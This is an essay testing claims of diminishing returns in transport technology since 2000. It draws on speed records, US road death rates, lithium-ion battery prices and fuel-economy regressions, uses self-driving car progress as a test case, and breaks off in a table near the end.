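# Diminishing Returns in Transport Technology Since 2000, Tested Against the Progress of Self-Driving Cars

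## The claim of diminishing returns and how it can be tested

Transport technology, meaning the vehicles, engines, roads and control systems that move people and goods, changed enormously between the late nineteenth century and about 1970. Cars replaced horses, jets replaced ocean liners, and motorways connected the cities of rich countries. Some economists and technology writers argue that it has improved much less since then, and some date the slowdown to around 2000. They often cite the self-driving car as evidence, which was a research project for decades before anyone could pay for a ride.

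Economists use the term "diminishing returns" when each further unit of time or effort brings a smaller improvement than the one before. The term means little without a specified improvement and input, and much of the argument about transport comes from people choosing different ones.

The strongest form of the claim is that the best transport in the richest countries improved by large factors before the late twentieth century and has improved by small factors since, even though engineers have kept working on it. Improvement here means gains in things travellers care about, such as speed, cost and safety. On this view, self-driving was the most likely exception, and it too has come slowly.

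### Kurzweil's law and the objection from transport

People who claim diminishing returns are usually arguing against the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that the speed, cost-effectiveness and overall power of a technology grow exponentially, because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He added that success attracts money, which raises the growth rate itself. His main evidence came from computing, where speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. But he applied the law to technology in general, and estimated that overall technical progress doubles about every decade.

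After Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the argument that technological progress accelerates to a wider public, critics offered transport as a counterexample. They wrote in the early 2010s that decades of very rapid progress had been followed by four decades of very little. The Blackbird spy plane and the Concorde airliner had both left service without a faster successor, and the speed record for a crewed aircraft dated from 1976. The critics acknowledged that self-driving cars might soon end this stagnation.

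The Blackbird and Concorde turned out to be weak examples of diminishing returns. Satellites took over the Blackbird's work, and Concorde failed for economic reasons, so a manufacturer could probably build a faster airliner today but would struggle to sell it. Defenders of progress also pointed to road deaths per mile, which had fallen steeply while cars got no faster. The critics then conceded that "no meaningful progress" was an overstatement, but argued more convincingly that a car of 2011 is much closer to a car of the 1950s than the 1950s car was to the horse carriages and early motor cars of 1900. They added that even steady improvement would contradict a law of *accelerating* returns.

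That last point is correct, but it sets a much lower standard for the claim, because a century of steady improvement would refute Kurzweil without showing any diminishing returns. The comparison of cars is weak for a different reason, since nobody quantified it. *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, an article from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, questions how anyone could quantify the comfort of a modern car against a Model T, and warns that people remember recent novelties better than old ones. It also finds that the pace of change looks plainly different depending on whether it is measured by processing power, patents or energy use.

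Kurzweil later stated the law more narrowly. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) applies it to "information technologies like computing", which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. Under that wording, a slow airliner is not a counterexample. But the law may soon cover transport again, as software begins to drive cars. Kurzweil said in a 2005 talk that "information technology is encompassing everything", according to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2005).

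### The wider stagnation argument and the S-curve reply

The objection is part of a broader argument about the whole economy. The economist Robert Gordon argues that the key technologies of modern life, including highways and air travel, were in place by 1970, and that innovation since then, with computing the one notable exception, could not match the pace of the preceding hundred years, which he calls "the special century". The journalist Wade Roush, summarising Gordon in 2019 in Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly*, listed self-driving cars with flying cars and nuclear fusion as technologies stuck at the prototype stage. Driverless taxis have since entered commercial service, so that example is out of date, but Gordon's argument did not depend on it.

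Aviation is the clearest example. In 1920 most aircraft were still made of wood and fabric. By 1970 jets flew at about 600 miles per hour, and airliners today fly slightly slower than that. Flying has since become safer and cheaper, and far more people do it. In eastern Europe since the 1980s, new motorways have halved some journey times and cheap flights have replaced twelve-hour drives to the sea. These gains come mostly from the spread of existing technology, whereas the stagnation argument concerns the technological frontier in the wealthiest countries. Freight is a harder case for the argument because Americans can now have almost anything delivered in two days, though container shipping, the biggest change in moving goods, mostly happened more than fifty years ago.

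The economist John Quiggin made a similar case in a review of Kurzweil's book, reposted as *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012). He wrote that technological change outside computing had "slowed to a crawl". As evidence, he said that Americans spent more time in the car for shopping and commuting than a generation earlier, often at lower speeds, and that his copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's day. These examples show the service people get, which is only loosely related to the state of technology. Time in the car depends on where people live and how many others are on the road, and air freight, which he chose not to pay for, could have delivered the book much sooner.

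The standard reply is that every technology eventually slows down and progress moves to another. Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off as it nears its limits. In his contribution to Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil describes long-run growth as a cascade of S-curves, in which a new method takes over as the old one reaches its limits. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth such method in computing.

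How much this reply explains depends on what the successor improves. Each new method in computing delivered more calculation per dollar, so that measure kept rising through all five methods. Nothing has yet raised the speed of passenger travel as the jet did after the propeller. If the successor can improve a different measure in a different field, the reply is consistent with any plateau (a stretch of years in which a performance measure does not improve) and loses most of its content. John Q reports an extreme version from Kurzweil's supporters, who say slow cars do not matter because people will upload their minds and travel at the speed of light.

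### What counts as slowing down

The shape of a curve can easily mislead, as three imaginary self-driving systems show. Each starts at 10,000 miles between failures, which is the average distance a car drives between events of a stated kind, such as injury crashes. The first system adds 10,000 miles every five years, the second doubles its distance every five years, and the third follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 200,000 miles.

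| Year | Linear (thousand miles) | Exponential (thousand miles) | S-curve (thousand miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| 15 | 40 | 80 | 59 |
| 20 | 50 | 160 | 91 |
| 25 | 60 | 320 | 125 |
| 30 | 70 | 640 | 154 |

After five years, the three systems would be indistinguishable. The linear system adds the same number of miles between failures every five years, so its percentage gain falls from 100% in the first five years to 17% in the last. The exponential system's progress accelerates when measured in miles between failures but slows when measured in failures per million miles, because its first doubling removes 50 failures per million miles and its last removes fewer than two.

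A fixed goal also makes progress harder to judge. Suppose the public will accept a driverless car only when it can go a million miles between failures. The exponential system reaches that goal in about year 33, and until then a critic can truthfully say that it has fallen short. The S-curve system never reaches the goal, but the two systems' records look much alike for the first decade.

"Diminishing returns" in transport can mean at least three things. The most common meaning is a slower pace, where a measure of performance improves less each year than it used to. Another is rising effort, where each equal improvement takes more money, engineering time or test driving than the one before. The third is falling value, where performance keeps improving but users gain less from it. For example, raising a car's top speed from 150 to 170 miles per hour adds little for drivers on a road with a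 limit of 70.

An industry that doubles its spending every few years can keep progressing at the same pace even as each step takes much more effort. John Q suggests we should expect this in software because some problems resemble weather forecasting, where linear gains in performance need exponential growth in computation. Progress is then quick on the easy components and at best linear on the hard ones, even while computing gets exponentially cheaper. Driving may well be such a problem because of its long tail, the many situations that are individually rare but together cause much of the remaining failures.

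### The vocabulary of self-driving

Most discussion of self-driving uses six levels defined by the engineering body SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases them on the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Each level describes how the system and the human divide that task and the job of coping when something goes wrong.

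| Level | SAE's name | The system | The human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does the whole driving task under set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
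| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does the whole task under set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it must | Need not drive |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does the same wherever a human could drive | Need not drive |

The set conditions, called the system's operating domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and hours it was designed for. Driver assistance ordinarily means a system that steers and brakes while a human watches the road. This corresponds to Level 2, although SAE gives the name "driver assistance" to Level 1. Driverless means that no human in the car is responsible for driving, though remote staff may give advice. Full self-driving, or Level 5, means driverless operation on any road and in any conditions a competent human could handle. The term does not refer here to Tesla's product of the same name, Tesla FSD.

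SAE International's levels of driving automation are a poor measure of progress. According to SAE, a level describes the roles that the design assigns to the human and the system, not how well either performs them. A slow shuttle on a closed campus and a taxi crossing a large city can both be Level 4, and years of safety improvements would not raise the taxi's level.

Disengagement counts are a flawed measure of progress. A disengagement is an event in which a human driver takes over from the system, or the system hands over control. California long required companies to report every disengagement during testing, including routine and precautionary takeovers, so a cautious test driver could make a good system look bad. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has dropped this requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights" (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*,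 2026). Companies must instead report takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation serious enough to stop the system driving reliably. The new rules date from April 28, 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026), and figures from before and after that date cannot be combined into one series.

### Why self-driving is a useful test, and an imperfect one

Self-driving is a good test of the claim for several reasons. Kurzweil's critics named it in advance as the technology that might prove them wrong, so neither side chose it after seeing the result. It can be measured against human drivers, whose performance changes only slowly, and its forecasts, test logs and crash reports are unusually public. It also bears on the main disagreement between the two sides, which is whether rapid growth in computing carries over into physical transport. ITIF gave cars as an example of a technology where processing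 power has little direct link to productivity, but self-driving would make that link more direct.

Self-driving cars are an imperfect test of diminishing returns in transport because they depend partly on software. Kurzweil counts driving among the recent breakthroughs of AI. Self-driving could progress quickly without any improvement in engines, tyres or roads, and slow progress could reflect the difficulty of perception and prediction rather than a limit in vehicle technology. It is also only one technology. Batteries or aircraft might have progressed quite differently over the same years, and any conclusion about transport as a whole has to account for them.

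### What each reading predicts

If progress has slowed since 2000, yearly percentage gains in speed, safety or efficiency should be smaller than in the decades before, with a visible change near that date. Gordon's argument and the aviation comparison both place the slowdown around 1970. A slowdown in 1970 followed by steady improvement ever since would support Gordon but not the claim about 2000. Only a few research cars drove themselves before 2000, so the self-driving record provides little evidence about a break there. It can show whether the doubling time of miles between failures has lengthened as the systems matured, provided the operating domain stays the same. A company that moves its cars from quiet suburbs to a dense city centre may report more failures per mile even if its software has improved.

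If progress requires rising effort, each halving of the failure rate should take more money, engineering time or test miles than the last. A steady fall in the failure rate does not refute this, because spending may have grown just as steadily. Testing it requires data on both effort and the failure rate, but companies publish far less about what they spend on an improvement than about the improvement itself.

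If diminishing returns means falling value, later improvements should benefit users less than earlier ones did. Self-driving cars probably show the opposite pattern at first. Halving the failure rate of a supervised car may save lives, but it doesn't free up the driver's time. Most of that time is freed at once, when the driver can stop watching the road. The value of each improvement should start to fall only after that, as companies extend the service from busy districts to roads with few passengers.

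The S-curve reply can also be tested if its defenders commit to specific measures. Old measures such as top speed should be flat while some newer measure of the same service, such as crashes per mile or the cost of a driverless trip, improves quickly. If the newer measures are flat as well, transport has stopped improving, though progress may have shifted to another field.

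## Long-run records of speed, safety and battery cost

Travel speeds, road deaths and battery prices all have records long enough to compare progress before and after 2000. Progress in speed slowed most clearly, but it did so around 1970. Road deaths per mile kept falling at much the same pace until about 2010, and battery prices fell quickly until 2025.

### Travel speeds since 1750

Stagecoaches averaged about 5 miles per hour in 1750. Better roads and lighter vehicles had roughly doubled that by the 1830s, when railways began to replace coaches. Express steam trains ran at about 50 miles per hour by 1850, propeller airliners cruised at about 180 in the late 1930s, and jets flew at about 600 by 1970. Between 1830 and 1970, the speed of the fastest ordinary way to travel rose about sixtyfold, or 3% a year.

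Most of that rise came from switching between modes. *Development of Operational Speed for Major Transport Modes, 1750-2020*, an entry in an online textbook of transport geography, reports that a single mode's operational speed, the speed it can keep up across a whole network, usually climbs soon after the mode is introduced. Once engineers have solved the main technical problems, the speed levels off, as in the S-curve, and stays level until the mode disappears or a new technology, such as the jet engine, starts another climb. In the meantime, operators work on efficiency, especially energy use.

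Door-to-door travel times follow a similar pattern. *Our World Accelerated* (Litman, 2025) compares present journeys with an 1888 map of travel times from London. New York was five to ten days away then and is five to ten hours away now, and the whole map is roughly correct today if its days are read as hours, which is a 24-fold gain. Air speeds have not risen since the 1960s, so nearly all of the gain came in the first eighty years or so, at roughly 4% a year.

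Concorde is the one exception in the air. It carried passengers at about 1,350 miles per hour from 1976 until 2003, and when it retired, the top speed of scheduled flight fell by more than half. But a record of typical speeds would show little change at either date, because airlines flew only fourteen Concordes.

High-speed rail improved more than aviation after 1970. Japan's first line opened in 1964 at 130 mph, French trains reached 186 mph in 1989, and Chinese trains reached 217 mph in 2008. Through 2025 no train on wheels ran faster than that in regular service. The top speed therefore rose by about 1.2% a year from 1970 to 2000 and 0.6% a year from 2000 to 2025. The biggest change after 2000 was in how many people could use such trains. China built more than 28,000 miles of high-speed line, which transformed travel between its cities but advanced the technology only a little.

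Average speeds on ordinary roads may have fallen. Litman writes that traffic speeds in North America peaked about 1970, and that the average car commute in the United States slowed by about 30% between 1970 and 2017, or 0.8% a year. The supporting chart begins in 1977, so it cannot show a peak in 1970. Commuting speed is also a poor measure of the cars themselves, for the same reasons that Quiggin's figures on time spent driving are.

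### The land-speed record

The land-speed record is much less useful to travellers, but its dates and figures are exact. According to Road & Track's *Already Broken* (2022), the first recognised record was 39.24 miles per hour, set in 1898 by a French count in an electric car. The table shows the record at the start of each later plateau and the average gain since the previous row.

| Year | Record (mph) | Gain (mph per year) | Gain (% per year) |
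|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 39 | | |
| 1909 | 126 | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| 1939 | 369 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 1970 | 622 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| 1997 | 763 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 2026 | 763 | 0 | 0 |

Speed increased at an almost constant rate in miles per hour for seventy years, which means its percentage growth slowed from the beginning. Both descriptions are correct, so someone could use the first to argue against diminishing returns before 1970 or the second to argue for them.

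The averages also hide long pauses. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological forecasting, lists plateaus of 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970. AI Impacts identified these by eye, without statistical tests. The second is not quite flat, since the record rose by about 25 miles per hour in 1947. The current plateau has lasted 29 years, two years longer than the longest of these.

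Jet engines ended the second long plateau in the land speed record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, which relies on unverified data from Wikipedia, puts the record's growth at 1.8 miles per hour a year before the second jet car arrived in 1964, and at 164 a year from then through 1965. By 1960, there had been two decades of evidence that cars had reached their limit. In a sense they had, because no car driven through its wheels has held the record since 1964, and the later holders were more like aircraft than cars.

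Money also affects how long a speed record stands. Bloodhound, a British project to build a car that could reach 1,000 miles per hour, ran out of funds in 2018. Only a handful of teams have tried to break the land speed record in a generation, so it could stand for a long time even without a technical obstacle.

### Why speeds stopped rising

Physics makes speed expensive. The force of air resistance on a vehicle is

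D = ½ρv²CA,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, A the frontal area and C a number that depends on the shape. The energy needed to push through each mile of air grows with the square of the speed, and the power needed grows with its cube. If the shape stays the same, a vehicle that gets 3% faster every year needs more than 9% more power every year. This raises the cost steadily but sets no ceiling. Something closer to a ceiling exists only for airliners, which cruise at about 85% of the speed of sound. Just above that, C rises sharply. Concorde got past this barrier, so it is not an absolute limit either.

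The cost of energy explains more. *Speed Improvement Potential by Transport Mode*, from the same textbook, reports that many container ships now sail more slowly than they could, a practice that shipping companies adopted when fuel prices rose. A lack of technology cannot be the reason, since the ships' engines could already go faster. In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound, about 15% faster than other airliners. The airlines also preferred lower fuel bills to speed, so Boeing dropped it and developed the aircraft that became the 787.

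Noise explains much less. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, which kept Concorde to ocean routes and shrank the market for any successor. (In June 2025 the US president ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban.) But the ban never applied over the Atlantic, where Concorde flew for 27 years without a competitor, and noise does not explain why ships slowed down.

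Road speeds are limited mostly by law and by human ability. Few highways allow more than about 70 miles per hour, though family cars have been able to exceed that for decades. *Speed Improvement Potential by Transport Mode* argues that most drivers could not cope with more than about 75 miles per hour on highways or 37 in towns, and that only automated vehicles could overcome this limit. If so, self-driving cars could end the plateau in road speeds, but probably only to a limited extent. The energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed, and faster reactions do not change that or improve a pedestrian's chances of surviving being hit.

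Congestion is a good explanation for falling average speeds. It slows city traffic and has led airlines to schedule longer flight times than in earlier decades. It also affects freight railways, where a faster train uses up more of the track's capacity. But congestion is a poor explanation for flat maximum speeds, because it does not affect cars on an empty motorway or aircraft over the ocean.

People clearly wanted faster travel while it was getting cheaper, so whether demand was weak depends on what they were being asked to pay for. Litman notes that most people spend 60 to 80 minutes a day travelling, and that when travel gets faster they go further instead of staying at home longer. Motor vehicle travel per person stopped growing only in the early twenty-first century, about thirty years too late to explain a plateau that began around 1970.

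Demand for extra speed weakens as travel gets faster, because each equal increase in speed saves less time than the one before. Raising the speed of a 3,000-mile flight from 300 to 600 miles per hour cuts the time from ten hours to five. Raising it to 900 saves only another hour and forty minutes and uses much more fuel. On a short flight, the time saved is small compared with the time spent at airports. On a night flight from New York to London, many passengers would rather sleep than arrive at three in the morning.

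Energy cost and the falling value of extra speed explain most of the plateau in the air and at sea, while human drivers, crash risk and congestion explain most of it on the roads. The speed plateau therefore supports the claim of diminishing returns in two senses, since further gains take more effort and are worth less. It is weak evidence that engineers ran out of ideas, because for most of the period their customers wanted something other than speed. Litman reports that the real cost of air travel per mile halved between 1979 and 2011, a fall of about 2% a year, although increased competition between airlines contributed.

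### Road deaths per mile

Defenders of progress in transport pointed to road deaths, and they had a strong case for most of the record. The table shows US road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, taken from the federal series, and the average yearly change since the previous row.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 15.1 | |
| 1940 | 10.9 | −3.2% |
| 1950 | 7.2 | −4.0% |
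| 1960 | 5.1 | −3.5% |
| 1970 | 4.7 | −0.7% |
| 1980 | 3.35 | −3.4% |
| 1990 | 2.08 | −4.7% |
| 2000 | 1.53 | −3.0% |
| 2010 | 1.11 | −3.2% |
| 2020 | 1.34 | +1.9% |
| 2025 | 1.10 | −3.9% |

The trend in this series broke after 2010, not in 2000. The rate fell by 3% to 5% a year in every decade from the 1930s to the 2000s except the 1960s, when it rose for several years and Congress responded with the first federal safety standards for cars. It fell by 93% between 1930 and 2010, but in 2025 it was practically the same as in 2010.

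As with the speed record, whether returns appear to diminish depends on the unit. At the same percentage rate of decline, deaths per 100 million miles fell by 4.2 over ten years in the 1930s and by 0.4 in the 2000s. Measured by deaths avoided per mile, returns diminished for most of the century.

The jump around 2020 accounts for part of the lost progress. Americans drove much less in the first year of the pandemic and yet more of them died on the roads. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, connects the period with speeding, distraction and aggressive driving, citing the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Cars did not become more dangerous in the space of a few months, so the jump is a reminder that deaths per mile measure drivers as well as vehicles. But the rate had stopped falling before the pandemic. It was 1.08 in 2014 and 1.15 in 2015, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor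 Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the American road-safety regulator.)

The rate has since come back down. Deaths fell from 42,721 in 2022 to 36,640 in 2025, and by the end of that year NHTSA had counted fifteen consecutive quarters of decline. The latest figures, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, show that an estimated 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier, and that the rate was 1.02.

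Shepardson (2026), in *US traffic deaths fall in first half of 2026*, reported this as the lowest rate since 2014. The first half of the year is always safer than the second, so the fair comparison is with the first two quarters of 2014, when the rates were 0.99 and 1.03. On that basis, the improvement since 2021 has only returned the United States to where it was in 2014. Deaths in the second quarter of 2026 were only 0.2% lower than a year earlier, so the improvement may be ending.

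The United States could greatly reduce its road death rate with existing technology. Great Britain, where cars are broadly similar, had about 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, less than half the American rate.

### How much of the fall came from vehicles

Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, made the most thorough attempt to separate the contribution of vehicle technology, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015). He first estimated how well each device works, largely by comparing vehicles built just before its introduction with those built just after. Then he calculated how many more people would have died in each year's crashes without the devices. He estimated that they saved about 614,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, and that by 2012 they had cut the risk of death for people in cars and light trucks by 56%.

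The death rate per mile for all road users fell by 77% over the same years. A 56% cut alone would have left 44% of the original rate, so other changes must have reduced it to 23%. By this rough estimate, vehicle technology supplied slightly more than half of the improvement, and roads, emergency medicine and driver behaviour supplied the rest. The comparison is loose because Kahane's figure excludes pedestrians and cyclists. It also credits vehicle technology generously, because seat belts saved more than half of the lives he counted, and most American cars had belts for years before most Americans wore them.

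Medicine can still greatly reduce road deaths. NHTSA now supports ambulance crews that give blood transfusions before patients reach hospital, and cites research in which this reduced deaths among severely bleeding patients by 37%. If the practice spreads, deaths per mile will fall without any change to cars.

The newest widespread safety device is automatic emergency braking (Level 0 on SAE's scale), which brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. In January 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers and NHTSA share data, reported that American cars with the system rear-ended other vehicles 49% less often than those without it. The reduction rose from 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 to 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

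A device that prevents half of a common type of crash is a major advance, and it arrived well after 2000. Later versions improved more slowly, cutting the share of crashes the system failed to prevent from 54% to 48%, or about 2% a year. The version that detects pedestrians reduced the crashes it was designed for by only 9%.

The death rate could stay flat while cars improved partly because rear-end collisions, though frequent, kill relatively few people. Pedestrian deaths rose by about three-quarters between 2010 and 2022, and emergency braking has done least to prevent those deaths. New devices also spread slowly, because the average American car is more than twelve years old. The flat rate since 2010 therefore shows a plateau in road safety but is only weak evidence of one in vehicle technology.

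### Battery prices and electric cars

Electric cars held the land-speed record until 1902, but for most of the twentieth century batteries were too heavy and too expensive to compete with an engine. Lithium-ion batteries, on sale since 1991, changed that. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, combined 25 price series and found that the inflation-adjusted price per unit of energy stored had fallen by about 97% since 1991. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell by 13% a year.

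Those are prices for single cells. A car needs a pack, which contains many cells with their casing and electronics. Comparable figures for packs begin in 2010, when the average price was $1,474 per kilowatt-hour, according to Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. By 2025 it was $108, a fall of 16% a year. No series for speed or safety improved nearly as fast over a similar period.

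The average pack price then rose 5% to $117 per kilowatt-hour in BloombergNEF's latest annual survey, published on December 1, 2026, according to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. It was only the second annual rise since 2010, after one in 2022. In *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), BloombergNEF had expected prices to keep falling in 2026. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111 rather than $108, presumably because the new survey restates old prices in current dollars.

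The causes were mostly commercial and political. Prices of packs for storing electricity on the grid rose by 23% as demand soared, while those of packs for electric vehicles rose by 2% to $104. Prices increased by 16% in North America, where tariffs added to the cost, and fell by 4% in Europe. Lithium cost more than twice as much at the start of 2026 as a year earlier, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), though its price was still about 70% below its 2022 peak. Prices can also overstate technical progress, since part of the earlier fall came from Chinese factories making more cells than buyers needed.

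One bad year does not show that the technology has stalled. But Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery research, told Kothari that steep price drops come in an industry's early years, and the firm now expects more gradual declines. That slowdown would be the upper bend of an S-curve, about 35 years after the technology went on sale.

Cheaper batteries have made electric cars a large part of the market. IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that people bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, a quarter of new car sales worldwide, and that about 5% of cars on the road are now electric. The IEA has since raised its forecast for electric cars' share of 2026 sales to 29% (*Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets*).

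Annual electric car sales have risen by about 3.5 million each year since 2021, so the percentage growth rate has fallen, to 20% in 2025. Policy also strongly affects sales. Electric cars made up almost 55% of sales in China in 2025 and just under 10% in the United States, where sales in the last quarter were 45% lower than a year earlier after tax credits ended. Carmakers in both countries can buy much the same batteries, so sales reflect prices and subsidies more than the state of the technology.

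### The pace before and after 2000

The next table compares the main series. Each figure is the average improvement in percent per year, so a falling death rate or price counts as positive.

| Measure | Up to 1970 | 1970–2000 | Since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner cruising speed | 3.5 (from 1936) | 0 | Slightly below 0 |
| Land-speed record | 3.9 (from 1898) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Top speed of trains in service | No comparable series | 1.2 | 0.6 (to 2025) |
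| US road deaths per mile | 2.9 (from 1930) | 3.7 | 1.3 (to 2025) |
| Lithium-ion price | Not yet on sale | 13 (cells, 1992–2016) | 16 (packs, 2010–2025) |

Growth in the two longest speed series slowed sharply around 1970, consistent with Gordon's argument. Safety improved faster after 1970 and kept that pace until about 2010. Its average since 2000 is low because it combines ten years of normal progress with fifteen of none. Progress in battery cost shows no slowdown before 2026, but the two battery figures do not prove an acceleration, since they cover overlapping years and different products. Growth in train speed slowed after 2000, but the record moves in a few large steps, and one new model could reverse that finding. None of the series has its turning point in 2000, though someone who looked only at the last two columns would find a slowdown in most rows and might date it to that year.

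Of these cases, only batteries have good data on effort. Ziegler and Trancik found a learning rate of about 20%, meaning that the price falls by about 20% each time the total number of cells ever made doubles. If the price is proportional to Q^(−b), where Q is that total, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). At a 20% rate, the price halves each time the total grows almost ninefold, or just over three doublings. They also estimated learning rates using total energy capacity instead of the number of cells, for every period of seven years or more between 1991 and 2016, and found no clear trend towards lower rates in recent years.

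Battery prices fell by 13% a year for a quarter of a century, but each halving took far more production than the one before. The fall stayed fast because the market and research both grew rapidly, with yearly patent filings rising almost ten-thousandfold between 1977 and 2018. Nobody has comparable figures for the effort behind aircraft speed or road safety, so the flat stretches in those series could mean that progress became harder or that people stopped paying for it.

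Any single measure also misses improvements of other kinds. Lithium-ion cells became smaller and lighter as well as cheaper, and the energy that the best cells could store per litre rose from about 200 watt-hours in 1991 to more than 700 in 2018. To account for this, Ziegler and Trancik defined a cell's service as its energy capacity multiplied by its energy density, and calculated the price of that service. This raised their estimate of the annual rate of improvement from 13% to 17%. They acknowledge that giving the two qualities equal weight was arbitrary, and other weights would give other rates. The problem is greater for cars, because engineers can use a better engine to provide more horsepower, better fuel economy or a heavier and more comfortable car.

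## Statistical estimates of how fast cars have improved

Fuel economy, the best-known measure of a car's engineering, understates how much American cars improved between 1980 and 2006. Engineers became much better at turning fuel into motion, but carmakers used most of the gain to make cars more powerful and heavier, so new cars and light trucks went only about 15% further on a gallon in 2006 than in 1980. The average car on offer went from 111 horsepower to 247 and gained about 400 pounds, while its time from rest to 60 miles per hour fell from 13.1 seconds to 8.1.

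Buyers also moved toward light trucks, a category that includes pickups and most large SUVs. Light trucks grew from about 20% of American sales in 1980 to 51% in 2004. That shift lowers average fuel economy even if every model gets better.

### Holding weight and power fixed

Nobody builds 1980 cars with modern engines, so the effect of the technology alone has to be estimated. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, did this with a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors on one outcome. The data covered nearly all cars and light trucks on sale in the United States between 1980 and 2006, about 27,000 versions in total. For cars, the basic equation was

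ln(mpg) = T + b₁ ln(weight) + b₂ ln(horsepower) + b₃ ln(torque) + other features + error,

where T takes a separate value for each year. The b terms describe the trade-offs between cars on sale. A car that weighs 10% less than another goes about 4.2% further on a gallon, and one with 10% less horsepower goes about 2.6% further. T then shows how much further a car of a given year goes than a 1980 car of the same weight and power, and Knittel reads its growth as technical progress.

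By these estimates, extra horsepower lowered the average 2006 car's fuel economy by about 19%, and extra weight lowered it by about 5%. If carmakers had kept weight and power at 1980 levels, the fuel economy of the average car on offer would have risen by nearly 60%, from 23 miles per gallon to about 36. It actually rose to 27. The 60% figure may be slightly low, because the T values are logarithms and converting them exactly gives 62% to 69% for cars, depending on the version of the equation.

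The method's weakness is that T includes the effects of everything the equation leaves out. If carmakers fitted more expensive parts, T would rise without any advance in knowledge. Knittel checked for this with several indicators of spending on engine technology and concluded that the bias was probably small. The choice of what to hold fixed matters more. A lighter body that offers the same room and comfort is an advance, but an equation that compares cars of equal weight does not measure it.

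### A broader estimate from 1975

*Quantifying efficiency technology improvements in U.S. cars from 1975–2009* (MacKenzie and Heywood, 2015) estimates how much less fuel new cars would have used per mile if acceleration, features and functionality had stayed at their 1975 levels. The paper is based on MacKenzie's doctoral thesis, *Fuel Economy Regulations and Efficiency Technology Improvements in U.S. Cars Since 1975* (2013), which sets out the calculation in detail.

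The estimate begins with a regression like Knittel's, run on 29,829 versions of cars, with acceleration in place of horsepower. The year term for 2009 is −0.877, so a 2009 car used 42% as much fuel (e^(−0.877)) as a 1975 car of the same weight and acceleration. The next step accounts for lighter materials and designs, which MacKenzie estimated would have made the average car about 35% lighter if carmakers had not added equipment and size. Fuel use falls by about 0.69% for each 1% of weight removed, so the lighter car would use 74% as much fuel (0.65^0.69). Multiplying 42% by 74% gives 31%, so a 2009 car that offered what a 1975 car did would use less than a third as much fuel.

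The saving depends heavily on how "the same car" is defined. It is about 50% at constant weight and power, nearly 60% at constant weight and acceleration, and about 70% at constant acceleration and features. This partly explains why the earlier estimates that MacKenzie lists range from 0.7% to 3.6% a year.

MacKenzie and Heywood found that potential fuel use fell by 5% a year from 1975 to 1990 and by 2.1% a year from 1990 to 2009. At those rates, a car that needed 100 gallons to travel some distance in 1975 would need 46 in 1990 and 31 in 2009. Had the earlier rate continued, it would have needed only 17 in 2009. Halving fuel use takes under 14 years at the earlier rate and about 33 years at the later one.

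Car technology improved about two-fifths as fast after 1990 as before, but fuel use per mile fell only a sixth as fast, so fuel figures alone exaggerate the slowdown. Fuel use per mile fell by about 43% in the earlier period, or 3.7% a year, and by about 11% in the later one, or 0.6% a year. The two measures differ because carmakers turned about 80% of the potential saving into lower fuel use before 1990 and only 34% afterwards.

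### When the slowdown came

MacKenzie and Heywood divided their data at 1990, so the two rates don't show that progress slowed abruptly that year. The table uses the yearly terms in the regressions to show average technical progress in cars over shorter periods, in percent per year, calculated from the logarithms. MacKenzie's figures in the table leave out the savings from lighter materials, so they are lower than the combined rates above.

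| Period | Knittel: fixed weight and power | MacKenzie: fixed weight and acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | No data | 4.0 |
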